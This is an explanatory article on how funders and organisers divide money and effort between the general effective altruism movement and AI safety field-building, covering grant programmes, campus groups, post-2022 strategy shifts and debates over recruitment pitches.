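# Building a general longtermist movement or building specific fields such as AI safety

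## What a general movement and a cause-specific field are

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good and then doing it. The name also covers the community around that project. AI safety is work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Many donors fund both to protect the long-term future, and they have argued for years about how much each should get.

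A funder with money for one organiser at one university faces a small version of this decision. The organiser could run an EA group, which invites students to compare the world's problems and choose a career accordingly, or an AI safety group, which teaches one problem to students who may never compare it with any other. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, once faced this choice within one programme, the University Organizer Fellowship. It typically paid American undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour, so a student working ten hours a week for thirty weeks a year cost roughly $6,300 to $8,100. Group expenses commonly added $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

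AI safety groups and EA groups now apply to different organisations for support, though someone still has to decide how much money each side receives. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for that field. It had already passed EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Wages for AI safety group organisers have mostly ended. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025) describes support for a new group as $500 to start, then a budget and a mentor, with stipends only for selected graduate students.

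Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Even a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered.

A general movement is a community that shares principles but leaves open which problem to work on. A cause-specific field consists of the people, organisations, training, jobs and shared knowledge devoted to one problem. This definition is close to the one in Bridgespan Group's *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (2020), which drew on an analysis of more than 35 fields. Field-building means spending to enlarge or improve such a field.

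The boundary between a general movement and a cause-specific field isn't sharp. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the community's own website, describes EA as both a research field and a practical movement, and the EA Forum's *Field-building* lists EA Global, the movement's main conference, as an example of field-building. One workable test is whether members who decide that some other problem matters more still have a place in the group. They do in an EA group, but mostly don't in an AI safety group.

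### Why pay for people and institutions

A donor worried about engineered pandemics could fund direct work, such as a laboratory developing better masks, and plenty of money goes to work of this kind. The donor could instead pay an organiser, hoping that some students will later do direct work themselves. A student usually first hears of a problem, then goes through a reading group, a course, a first project and perhaps a fellowship before getting a job that addresses it. Organisers call this sequence a pipeline.

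Funding a group that recruits people is attractive because of its leverage. If a group that costs $20,000 a year brings in one researcher every five years who would otherwise have done something else, the funder has paid $100,000 for a whole career. But students who would have found the field anyway shouldn't be counted, and organisers can rarely tell which students those are.

Institutions also matter because they support experts who can shape policy when governments take up an issue, as happened in bioethics. Muehlhauser (2017) studied this history in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy while the grantmaker was considering how to build up research on AI risk. From the 1960s onwards, new procedures such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised ethical questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on, and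 philanthropists paid for scholars who did. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Hastings Center much of its initial funding, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars were the available experts, and they shaped early laws and rulings. The subject also spread in medical schools, from none of the 94 that answered a 1972 survey requiring a course in it to 84% of schools by 1984.

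Muehlhauser found more broadly that the obvious methods often work. These include workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres for a research field, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for an advocacy community. But he chose cases partly because good histories of them existed, and few people write histories of fields that failed to develop. He also thought that the funders of bioethics "got lucky" in how much effect their early efforts had.

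There is also an argument from timing. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its grantmaking on those two problems argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. This matters a lot to people with short timelines, meaning those who expect transformative AI soon. Many of them give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a human expert. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

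### Four ways to make the appeal

Organisers can start a conversation with a newcomer in at least four ways, which are much like the appeals Zabel (2023) distinguishes in *EA and Longtermism*.

| Appeal | What a newcomer has to accept | What the programme teaches | Where organisers expect people to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-first | Strangers, and perhaps animals, matter too, and some ways of helping do far more good than others | How to compare problems, weigh evidence and change one's mind | Any problem that compares well: global health, farm animals, pandemics, AI; or giving to charity from an ordinary job |
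| Longtermism-first | People in the far future count, there may be vast numbers of them, and actions now can affect them | The ethics of future generations, and which present events could have lasting effects | Mostly reducing existential risk |
| Risk-first | New technology could destroy humanity fairly soon, and people can lower the chance | The main risks, how likely each is and what might reduce it | AI safety or biosecurity |
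| Cause-first | One danger, such as uncontrolled AI, is serious, and the newcomer's skills could help | The technical and political details of that problem | A job in that field |

All four exist or have existed on campuses. Bergal's *Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer* described a fellowship open to groups about longtermism, existential risk reduction, rationality and AI safety as well as EA, a much wider range than CEA's earlier programme funded. Stanford has had both an EA group and an Existential Risks Initiative. MIT AI Alignment is a cause-first group.

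Groups further down the table ask students to accept less moral philosophy and more claims about the world. An EA group asks a student to accept very little about technology, but it does ask for impartiality, the idea that one should help those who need it most even if they are far away or unlike oneself. Many people find that demanding. An AI safety group can skip moral theory, but a student who thinks dangerous AI is a fantasy has no reason to come back.

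The step from longtermism-first to risk-first puzzles outsiders most often, since both lead to similar work. Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a $10 billion programme lowered the chance of human extinction in the next few decades by a tenth of a percentage point. About eight billion people are alive, so in expectation the programme would save eight million of them at $1,250 each, and someone with no interest in future generations could happily support it. If the reduction were a thousand times smaller, the cost would rise to $1.25 million a life, and the case would depend much more on the people who might live later. So whether a recruit needs longtermism depends largely on how big and how near the risk is and on how much anyone can do about it, which nobody can measure with any confidence.

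Cause-first teaching still involves comparison, because an AI safety student has to choose between, say, technical research, government policy and the internal rules of AI companies. Cause prioritisation means comparing problems to decide which deserve the next unit of money or work, and EA groups treat it as their central skill. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who helped set up MIT AI Alignment after running Stanford's EA group, argues in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) that choosing within AI safety requires many of the same habits of thought. He concedes that the AI safety groups he knew had put less emphasis on careful reasoning and truth-seeking, and that emphasising them felt "slightly unnatural" there.

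### What the money buys

Most of the money on the general side pays for ways to meet the ideas and the people who hold them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports university groups with mentoring, funding, organiser retreats and a library of guides, as its *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program* describes. The groups run introductory fellowships, which are more like seminar series than paid posts. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, report that about 935 people finished one in 2025 at the groups CEA supports most closely, and that 769 more completed an online course. EA Global conferences drew 2,943 people, and the regional EAGx events drew 3,238. CEA also runs an online forum, a board of job and training opportunities, and a four-day online bootcamp for people changing career.

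AI safety has its own introductory courses and student groups, but a larger part of its money goes to training for particular jobs. Kairos (2026) describes programmes across this range. Its Pathfinder programme supports over 100 group organisers a semester, up from 15. Its research programme, SPAR, pairs beginners with mentors; it received 6,000 applications in its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos also runs workshops of about 30 people for those about to change career, and a residency for generalists, who can run projects and organisations instead of doing research. Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to this work over two years.

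These figures can't show which side is cheaper per person. CEA counts people who took part in something, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that they do not credit CEA with every career change that followed. Kairos used a far narrower measure, counting people who reached full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and found around 80. Both organisations were also describing their own work while recruiting staff. The programmes reach people at different stages, so one student could easily appear in both sets of numbers.

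The same funder often supports both the general movement and specific fields. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice on a University of Washington website, advertises a single funding call for courses, fellowships, conferences and retreats on effective altruism, biosecurity, global catastrophic risks and several other subjects.

### Why AI safety grew up inside EA

The choice between movement and field looks different for different causes because not all of them began as branches of EA. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), Tom Barnes sketched AI safety as much closer to EA than global health or animal welfare were, at least until about 2022. He offered the sketch as rough speculation, and one reader asked what it was based on besides intuition. Another reader correctly replied that global health and animal welfare existed before EA and without it, whereas AI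 safety "grew up inside EA".

EA donors provide only a small share of the money spent on global health. A third reader compared the roughly $400 million they spent on global health and development in 2021 with the nearly $70 billion of international aid for health that year, and put EA's share at about 0.6%, which the reader called a really crude estimate. Someone who wants to fight malaria can have a full career without ever meeting an effective altruist. Animal advocacy also had its own base. Muehlhauser found that, like environmentalism, it grew mostly through a large network of small funders.

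AI safety had nothing comparable. It concerned a danger from machines that nobody had yet built, so there were no victims to organise and no ministry responsible for it, and most AI researchers were busy making the systems work. Anyone who spent ten years on the problem had to trust a long chain of argument and care about a disaster that might never come. EA attracted people willing to reason that way, as did the rationalist community, a loose network around the website LessWrong whose members try to think more clearly and were discussing the dangers of AI before EA had a name.

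Zabel, who ran grantmaking on this kind of recruitment at Open Philanthropy, adds that when the risks seemed remote, whether someone worked on them was more likely to depend on EA and longtermist views. She was surprised by how many people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through EA, even allowing for how heavily organisers had recruited there. She notes that many others came through the rationality community. This is one person's impression, and she gives no count.

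Pandemic preparedness falls in between. Public-health agencies and government biodefence programmes are much older than EA, and they employ far more people than EA donors could. Fewer people have worried about engineered pandemics bad enough to threaten civilisation, and longtermist donors have mattered more in that area.

AI safety has since outgrown these origins. MacAskill (2025), one of EA's founders, writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety has become a field with "its own momentum and independent set of institutions", and that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on campuses.

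### A dispute about shares

Very few people in this debate want to end the other approach. Jeyapragasan argues for AI safety groups "on the margin", meaning he would give them a larger share of any additional money, but he says EA movement-building should continue to some extent. Zabel guesses that a medium-sized shift away from EA-first recruitment would be good to try for a few years. On the other side, Zach Robinson confirmed when he became CEA's chief executive in 2024 that it would stay principles-first, promoting EA principles above any one cause, and wrote of the two approaches, "Both should exist".

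MacAskill says he has met people deep in AI safety who regard EA as a legacy movement and do not mind if it fades. He disagrees with them. Their attitude is the nearest thing to an extreme position, but it does not amount to a proposal to stop funding EA immediately.

A funder with a budget of hundreds of millions can easily adjust how much goes to general and cause-specific work, but dividing effort is much harder on a campus with only one student willing to run a group. This situation is common. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded project that looks for students to found groups, counted AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities in 2026. Jessica McCurdy, who now leads CEA's work on growth, wrote *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (2023) for organisers in this position. She thought both kinds of group could plausibly be very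 valuable, but was fairly confused about which was worth more, and advised organisers to put a good deal of weight on personal fit. EA groups also produce AI safety researchers, so an excellent EA group might produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group, and its organiser might also find the right student to start an AI safety group.

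## How organisations and funders moved towards cause-specific work after 2022

Two events in November 2022 changed the balance between building a general longtermist movement and building the field of AI safety. On 11 November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, filed for bankruptcy. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within weeks millions of people were using an AI system that could write essays and computer code.

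FTX money had paid for the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. Some organisations lost promised grants they had planned around, while others worried that the bankrupt company's estate would reclaim money they had already received. The scandal also damaged EA's reputation.

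ChatGPT made AI safety easier to explain. In 2019, organisers of AI safety groups had to persuade students that AI might one day be powerful enough to worry about. By early 2023, many students had used ChatGPT, so groups could start on the technical and political questions much sooner.

The two events were only nineteen days apart, so their effects are very hard to separate. A funder that moved money from EA to AI safety in 2023 might have wanted distance from a scandal, concluded that powerful AI was coming sooner than it had thought, or been carrying out older plans.

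### Open Philanthropy renames its programme

In March 2022 Claire Zabel published an update on the four-person grantmaking team she led at Open Philanthropy. She called it the Longtermist Effective Altruism Movement-Building team, though the programme's formal title was Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), and she hoped to increase its grants sharply. By the end of September 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) was advertising jobs on the team under a new name, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Its parent division also changed its name, from Longtermism to Global Catastrophic Risks.

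A global catastrophic risk is one that could do severe harm across the world, even if civilisation would recover. In describing the programme, Open Philanthropy wrote of risks that could endanger billions of people, which people can worry about without being longtermists.

Open Philanthropy told job applicants in late 2023 that the team wanted to help young fields grow, particularly AI safety, because transformative AI might be only years or decades away. Its recent grantees included both broader organisations, such as CEA, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the team behind LessWrong, and student groups at Harvard and MIT doing technical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

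In 2022, before the name change, Open Philanthropy directed over $100 million through the programme, more than double the previous year's amount. CEARCH, a research organisation within EA, examined a broader category it called meta funding, which is money for work that helps other people do good, such as recruitment, fundraising and comparing causes. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder in this category, and its decisions caused most of the change from year to year.

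| Year | Meta funding from all the funders CEARCH counted | Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic-risk capacity building |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $109 million | Starting level |
| 2022 | $193 million | Three times the 2021 level |
| 2023 | $117 million | Twice the 2021 level |

CEARCH left out FTX's grants because the estate was still reclaiming them, which made the money more like a loan. Including them would make the 2022 peak higher and the later drop steeper. If Open Philanthropy's 2022 total was close to $100 million, CEARCH's ratios imply roughly $33 million for 2021 and $67 million for 2023, though the two organisations may have classified grants differently. By May 2025, the programme had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million.

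These totals don't show how much money moved from EA to AI safety. CEARCH classed $274 million of the three-year total as longtermist and only $53 million as serving several causes at once. However, the longtermist share included a good deal of general community building. CEARCH did report much greater interest in building fields outside EA, and gave AI safety as its example.

Later figures are also unclear. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, first concluded that EA grants had fallen steadily since 2022, but withdrew the conclusion after readers supplied data from more funders. One reader calculated that, in the original dataset, meta grants were 21% lower in 2024 than in 2022 and longtermist grants were 13% lower. Jacco's quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants alone showed more money for AI than in earlier years and about the same for other areas.

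### Separate channels for EA and AI safety

The clearest changes were administrative. On 13 August 2024 the capacity-building team published two calls for applications, both of which appear in a list of posts by Eli Rose, one of its grantmakers. One was for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI, and the other was for programmes and events on catastrophic risk, effective altruism and other topics. People planning AI safety courses and EA conferences now applied through separate calls.

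That December the team divided student groups along the same line. Open Philanthropy announced that CEA would take over all its funding for EA groups, but it kept the AI safety groups, which received the vast majority of its other student-group money. The team explained that student groups needed a lot of attention and that CEA already mentored many EA organisers. It also mentioned that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies. The team said its view of the groups' value had not changed, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) took the transfer as an endorsement.

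Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduate organisers at the same time, for a different reason. It thought students who promote unusual ideas should not also have to defend unusual pay. It called the decision difficult because the stipends had value. One critic on the EA Forum replied that if paying organisers was cost-effective, stopping to look frugal wasted money and would be awkward for a club about cost-effectiveness to explain.

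In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving and turned its focus areas into funds. Two of these, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, now share the capacity-building work. The second also supports EA projects concerned with catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving said that the team and its work had stayed the same, that the programme had always mixed AI projects with broader ones, and that it would continue to fund CEA. In April 2026 the second fund's page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, still listed strengthening the EA movement among the fund's aims.

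The programme's name changed more than its contents did, at least at first. The amount of money for AI changed later. Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to make around $1 billion in catastrophic-risk grants in 2026, across AI and biosecurity. In Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of its AI staff gave about the same figure for AI alone, from Good Ventures. The two forecasts aren't quite consistent, and both include research and policy work, so neither is a budget for field-building.

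Both notices describe a shortage of grantmakers rather than money. One reader found this puzzling and named five AI safety organisations that they thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The grantmaker declined to discuss particular groups, but replied that an organisation might have a funding gap because it wanted a wider range of funders, because the extra spending would fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody had found time to assess it.

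Other funders have grown too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its work

80,000 Hours advises people on doing good through their careers. It has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but it also published research and interviews on many other problems, which brought people with quite different interests into EA. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well.

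80,000 Hours decided to focus on AI mainly because it thought AGI might arrive soon. In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) called AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people could influence AGI more easily before laws and norms settled, and that it had too few staff to cover AI properly alongside everything else. It presented the decision as an application of EA principles, reached by asking how it could do the most good.

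The effect varied across the organisation. Little changed for the career advisers, who already gave priority to people interested in AI. The job board kept listing global health jobs, though with a higher bar, since adding one takes almost nothing away from AI. Readers could assume that no new articles on global health would appear for the foreseeable future, because anyone writing one could have written about AI instead. The staff now ask how much a piece of work would help AI go better, rather than how closely it relates to AI, so work on engineered pandemics can still qualify.

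80,000 Hours said it would do less to build the EA community and "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI, and it accepted that those areas would become more neglected. It called the change a bet that might not work. It hoped other people would start new advice services, for example on nuclear security, and pointed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers, Probably Good and CEA.

One long-time reader wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work under a new name and keep at least a small version of the old service. The reader argued that newer projects could not quickly replace the search rankings and trust that 80,000 Hours had built over thirteen years. A staff member replied that a separate AI website was still possible, but that the existing site did not reflect the urgency the organisation felt, and that readers deserved to know what the organisation believed. The old articles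 and the general career guide would stay available.

The announcement on 80,000 Hours' website referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026, but now refers to AGI "within the next decade". In a note, 80,000 Hours explains that it still finds 2030 plausible but considers arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely, and that it gives neither period a probability above 50%. Focusing on AGI remains its default strategy, and it has set a reasonably high threshold for changing that.

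### CEA keeps the general approach

CEA could also have moved towards cause-specific work. Its board was open to other directions while it looked for a new chief executive, and in early 2024 CEA limited its Bay Area EA Global conference to catastrophic risks. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive, later attributed this to the priorities of CEA's funder, interest in trying a cause-specific conference, and the kind of people who had attended in the Bay Area before. The funder's priorities mattered a good deal because most of CEA's money came from the same capacity-building team at Open Philanthropy. The 2025 Bay Area conference was not limited to catastrophic risks.

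Robinson had already committed CEA to the principles-first approach in August 2024. The approach still allowed some causes to receive more attention than others. At the 2023 EA Global conferences, a third of the main-stage content dealt with questions that cut across causes. Existential risk made up 64% of the rest, or about 43% of the total. Robinson expected AI safety to keep receiving more attention than any other cause, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

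Engagement with CEA's programmes fell in both 2023 and 2024. CEA's chief executive and chief of staff call these declines moderate in their annual review (Zach and Oscar, 2026). In 2025 engagement grew by 20–25%, above CEA's target of 7.5–10%. CEA groups people by how involved they are, and counts anyone in a more involved group in the less involved groups too.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | Examples of what qualifies someone |
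|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 47,000 | 58,000 | Viewing three pages of the EA website, or clicking a link in the newsletter |
| Engaging repeatedly | 8,000 | 10,000 | Attending an EAGx conference, or finishing an online course |
| Starting to act | 3,900 | 4,900 | Attending EA Global |
| Working on a problem | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | Taking a role that CEA counts as high-impact after using its programmes |

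CEA produced all these numbers itself. The first three rows mostly measure attendance and reading, and only the last concerns later work. That row leaves out donations, and CEA extrapolated the end of the year because it lost access to its data in November 2025. The row also doesn't show how many of these people would have taken similar jobs without CEA.

The growth was also uneven. Attendance at EA Summits, which are smaller regional events, rose from 409 to 1,095 as CEA increased their number from three to nine. Attendance at virtual events more than doubled. But the number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%, and the number who read widely there and also posted or commented did not grow. CEA seems to have reached many more newcomers without much increasing activity on the Forum, its main place for discussion.

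It isn't clear whether the recovery has made up for the earlier losses. If CEA's engagement had fallen by 10% in each of the two bad years, a rise of 22% would bring it almost back to its 2022 level. A smaller fall would leave it above that level.

Higher spending does not explain much of the rise. CEA spent $20.5 million in 2025 on activities it had also run in 2024, an increase of only 0.4%, although its staff grew from 42 to 66. Some of the new staff came with functions that CEA absorbed, including EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds. Zach and Oscar conclude that CEA's cost-effectiveness probably improved substantially, but acknowledge that CEA still needs better ways to measure it. They chose a lower target of 10–15% for 2026 so that they could spend much of the year preparing for faster growth from 2027.

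### Training programmes and campus groups

In June 2025 Good Ventures awarded $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. This was more than CEA's operating costs for all of 2025, $21.8 million, though the grant may cover more than one year. ML4Good received about $955,000 in the same month for AI safety bootcamps.

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) offers talks, research mentoring and a community to people entering AI safety research. According to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*, two grants worth $2.3 million supported the research projects of MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists another $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Open Philanthropy made the MATS and FAR.AI grants through its Global Catastrophic Risks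 Capacity Building programme, which once had effective altruism in its name and was now directly funding AI safety field-building.

Grant records don't include how many students finished a course or what they did next, but Kairos has published figures on both. It reports that participation in its Pathfinder programme grew more than sixfold, and it counts the people who went on to full-time AI safety jobs, though some of them would probably have got such jobs anyway.

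Student groups matter to funders because people have often entered the field through them. When Open Philanthropy surveyed people working on promising projects to reduce existential risk, university groups accounted for roughly 9–23% of their routes into the work, making them one of the two most common routes. In 2023, Open Philanthropy saw a gap in support for these groups, because CEA's programme generally covered only EA groups and had few connections in AI, while Open Philanthropy itself had little to offer organisers besides money. It gave much the same reason in 2025 for handing most AI safety groups to Kairos, which could support organisers more actively.

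MacAskill's observation that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups fits this history. Each university has a limited number of students willing to run such groups, and AI safety now has its own funding, courses and mentors to attract them. Stanford's EA group was among several that CEA had to revive in 2025. But some EA groups may have collapsed for other reasons, such as organisers graduating or students losing interest after the FTX scandal, even where a new AI safety group had started at the same university.

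CEA's figures are evidence against a general retreat from campuses. At the university groups it supports most closely, about 935 people finished an introductory fellowship in 2025, up from roughly 760 the year before. Most of the increase came from a small pilot programme that gives certain universities extra help, where the number rose from 113 to 235. At the other groups, it rose from about 650 to 700. The figures exclude groups that CEA does not support closely, where displacement might be most common.

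By 2025, both sides were growing, but on very different budgets. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building roughly doubled that year, while CEA's spending was almost flat. More general work is also getting some new money. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), Coefficient Giving's budget for promoting effective donations and careers, which focuses on global health and wellbeing, has risen from about $10 million a year to about $30 million in 2026.

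## Whom each appeal recruits

Every claim that people must accept before joining a group keeps some of them out. They can include people who would have done the work well, and organisers rarely find out because those people never apply.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 students hear about a new group. After a few weeks of discussion, 300 of them would take the danger from AI seriously, and 200 would find EA's moral outlook attractive. If the two views were unrelated, only 60 students would accept both, and a group that insisted on EA first would lose 240 of the 300. If the same habits of mind led people to both views, the overlap might be 150, and the group would lose half. Much of the disagreement about recruitment is about the size of this overlap, which can also change over time. A student who dismissed AI risk in October may be willing to consider it in March, after coming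 to trust the judgement of EA members she has spent time with.

### The case for opening with the risk

In 2022 several people argued that organisers were asking newcomers to accept too much philosophy. Nanda (2022) used himself as an example in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He had recently joined the AI company Anthropic and expected his work on AI safety to account for the vast majority of his life's impact. Yet he did not really think of himself as a longtermist and cared significantly more about people alive now than about people in the distant future. As far as he could tell, these disagreements with common EA views made no important difference to what he did.

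Nanda thought the work could be justified if AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or if a biological catastrophe had at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He called these claims "really weird" and expected sensible people to doubt them, so he wanted organisers to spend their time on them. Each further premise was another chance to lose the listener. One reader objected that the short pitch left out much of the reasoning for putting existential risk first and ignored the many EAs who worked on something else. Nanda called the criticism fair, but replied that most people writing new EA pitches were already longtermists.

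Two months later, Alexander (2022) made a similar argument in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, citing a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those figures, anyone under about 50 had a personal stake. He argued that a conversation that began with descendants in the year 30,000 would get stuck on whether anyone could affect that year, when the important question was whether people now alive were likely to die soon.

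Alexander also looked for cases where longtermists and people focused on the present would choose differently. He imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone focused on the present would be indifferent, while a longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war. But Alexander admitted that the certain rescue of a billion people was unrealistic, and that he had needed it to make the two disagree. He thought longtermists might also care more about tiny increases in economic growth that compound over centuries, though he rarely saw them work on this.

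Zabel's memo turned these ideas into advice for organisers. She wrote it for a retreat in July 2022 and published it in June 2023, when she held most of its conclusions more strongly. It was addressed to people who already put existential risk first. She begins by observing that many of them had come to the work through EA but now stayed because they believed dangerous technology was coming soon. She concluded that a newcomer who shared this belief didn't need to accept the rest of EA's ideas.

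She also thought that the rest put off some capable people, who might find EA too utilitarian or too philosophical, or dislike the idea of being a do-gooder. The word "longtermism" could also suggest sustainability and far-off problems to people who might otherwise have worried about the next ten years. Meanwhile, the danger had become easier to believe because AI was visibly improving, more credible people were worried about it, and COVID-19 had shown how badly respected institutions could handle a disaster. Organisers could therefore now say directly that existential risks were large and near.

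The least supported step is the claim that EA's ideas were keeping good people away. Zabel said she sometimes saw hints of this but gave no count. She also argued that people with no interest in EA do much of the valuable work in global health and farm animal welfare, so one would expect such people to be useful in reducing existential risk too. Unlike AI safety, however, those two fields did not develop within EA, which weakens the comparison.

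Zabel proposed a reversal test to check whether habit explained the existing approach. She imagined that she and her colleagues woke up with no memory of how they had come to the subject, and then heard that an existential catastrophe might be near. She thought they would find it far too complicated to recruit others by first teaching them EA and the ethics of future generations. She also said her readers might overvalue the old approach because they had taken that route themselves, and many had friends, employees and a good reputation within EA.

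The test is a good way to expose habit, but people with no memories also wouldn't know that EA had produced many of the people in the field. Zabel's own strongest counterargument relied on this recruiting record. She knew of relatively few full-time workers on AI or biosecurity whom the existential-risk message alone had brought in, though she thought this was less true by 2023. It is hard to know how much weight to give this evidence. If organisers had made twenty EA pitches for every pitch about risk, and the risk pitch worked twice as well, EA would still have produced ten times as many recruits.

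For these reasons Zabel wanted to keep EA-first recruitment strong, and she expected it to continue attracting "lots of great people". She also hoped to add people who might nod along at an EA talk and then go off to do something they found more exciting.

The risk-first pitch warns people that they and everyone they love might die, a warning that applies equally to a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills 90% of humanity. But many organisers care mainly about existential catastrophes, which in practice often means AI. One reader of Zabel's memo complained that it was hardly transparent to recruit people with that warning and then direct them by the narrower concern. Another reader wanted to name the particular problem from the start, because more people, especially senior professionals in those areas, take an interest in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk generally. Zabel supported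 doing some of this too, but thought a broader label was still useful for teaching background ideas.

Both approaches also raise concerns about honesty. Zabel felt uneasy about introducing people to EA while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific. A third reader pointed out that it could also be dishonest for organisers to persuade people with reasons they did not find most compelling themselves, as when a longtermist organiser talks only about students' families. The reader suggested that organisers be open about their own views while explaining that other people might have different reasons to care.

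### Whether the work requires altruism

Reducing a risk can be well worth society's effort even when one person's small contribution does little for that person. The earlier calculation, in which a programme saved people alive today at $1,250 each, was about what a society or donor should fund, but a student choosing a career has to make a different one.

Suppose that 2,000 extra researchers, contributing equally, would together lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Each researcher would then lower it by five in a million. Across eight billion people, that would save 40,000 lives in expectation, a very large result for one career. But for the researcher and nine people she loves, the expected gain is only 0.00005 of a life. Her own chance of dying would fall by roughly an average American's risk of dying on the roads in two weeks.

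On these figures, concern for strangers is a good reason to spend forty years on the problem, even if it extends only to people alive today, so the work doesn't require longtermism. Fear for oneself and one's family is a very poor reason unless the researcher's personal contribution is unusually large. Jeyapragasan raised this doubt about his own preference for AI safety groups, worrying that people with too little altruism would eventually notice how small their chance of contributing was and leave.

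But people rarely choose jobs this way. Someone who finds the research interesting and earns a good salary doesn't need to justify the job by its effect on her own survival. Vanessa, an AI safety researcher who replied to Zabel's memo, had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission, but she wasn't a longtermist and cared far more about the people around her than about strangers. She said she would happily recruit talented people who joined because the mathematics was interesting. Nanda also found it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and from being around people who respected the work. Jeyapragasan had the impression that a large portion of the people working full-time on existential risk from AI, perhaps most, were not motivated mainly by impartial altruism. Altruism matters more when the job pays badly or means giving up a better one.

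In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill raised a different problem, that people who care only about the present may not reach the same conclusion about AI as longtermists. A woman who expects to live another 40 years might think that safe, advanced AI would give her 500 more. Even if she believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, she can expect to live 486 years on average with it and 40 without it. She has a reason to want that 10% lowered, but also a strong reason to oppose a long delay, since she might die while waiting. A longtermist would count all the generations that extinction would prevent, and might accept decades of delay to reduce the risk slightly. MacAskill feared that a message about AI's importance could lead some listeners to want to speed it up.

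His objection applies mainly to policy on the pace of AI. The woman in the example could still be an excellent safety researcher, and in many jobs her view about delay would never matter. But it would matter a great deal if she were advising a government on whether to pause AI development.

### How people react to the messages

Organisers argued about wording for years with little data. In 2022 MacAskill cited message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within EA, in support of longtermism. He took them to mean that the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. One of the three best messages was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children". But the other two warned of pandemics and of threats that children or grandchildren might face, so they could equally support a pitch about risk. None of the tested messages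 was specifically about AI.

Rethink Priorities later compared the terms more directly in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). It divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups, which saw only names (such as "existential risk reduction" and "longtermism"), only descriptions, or both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, and people chose it most often as their least favourite item.

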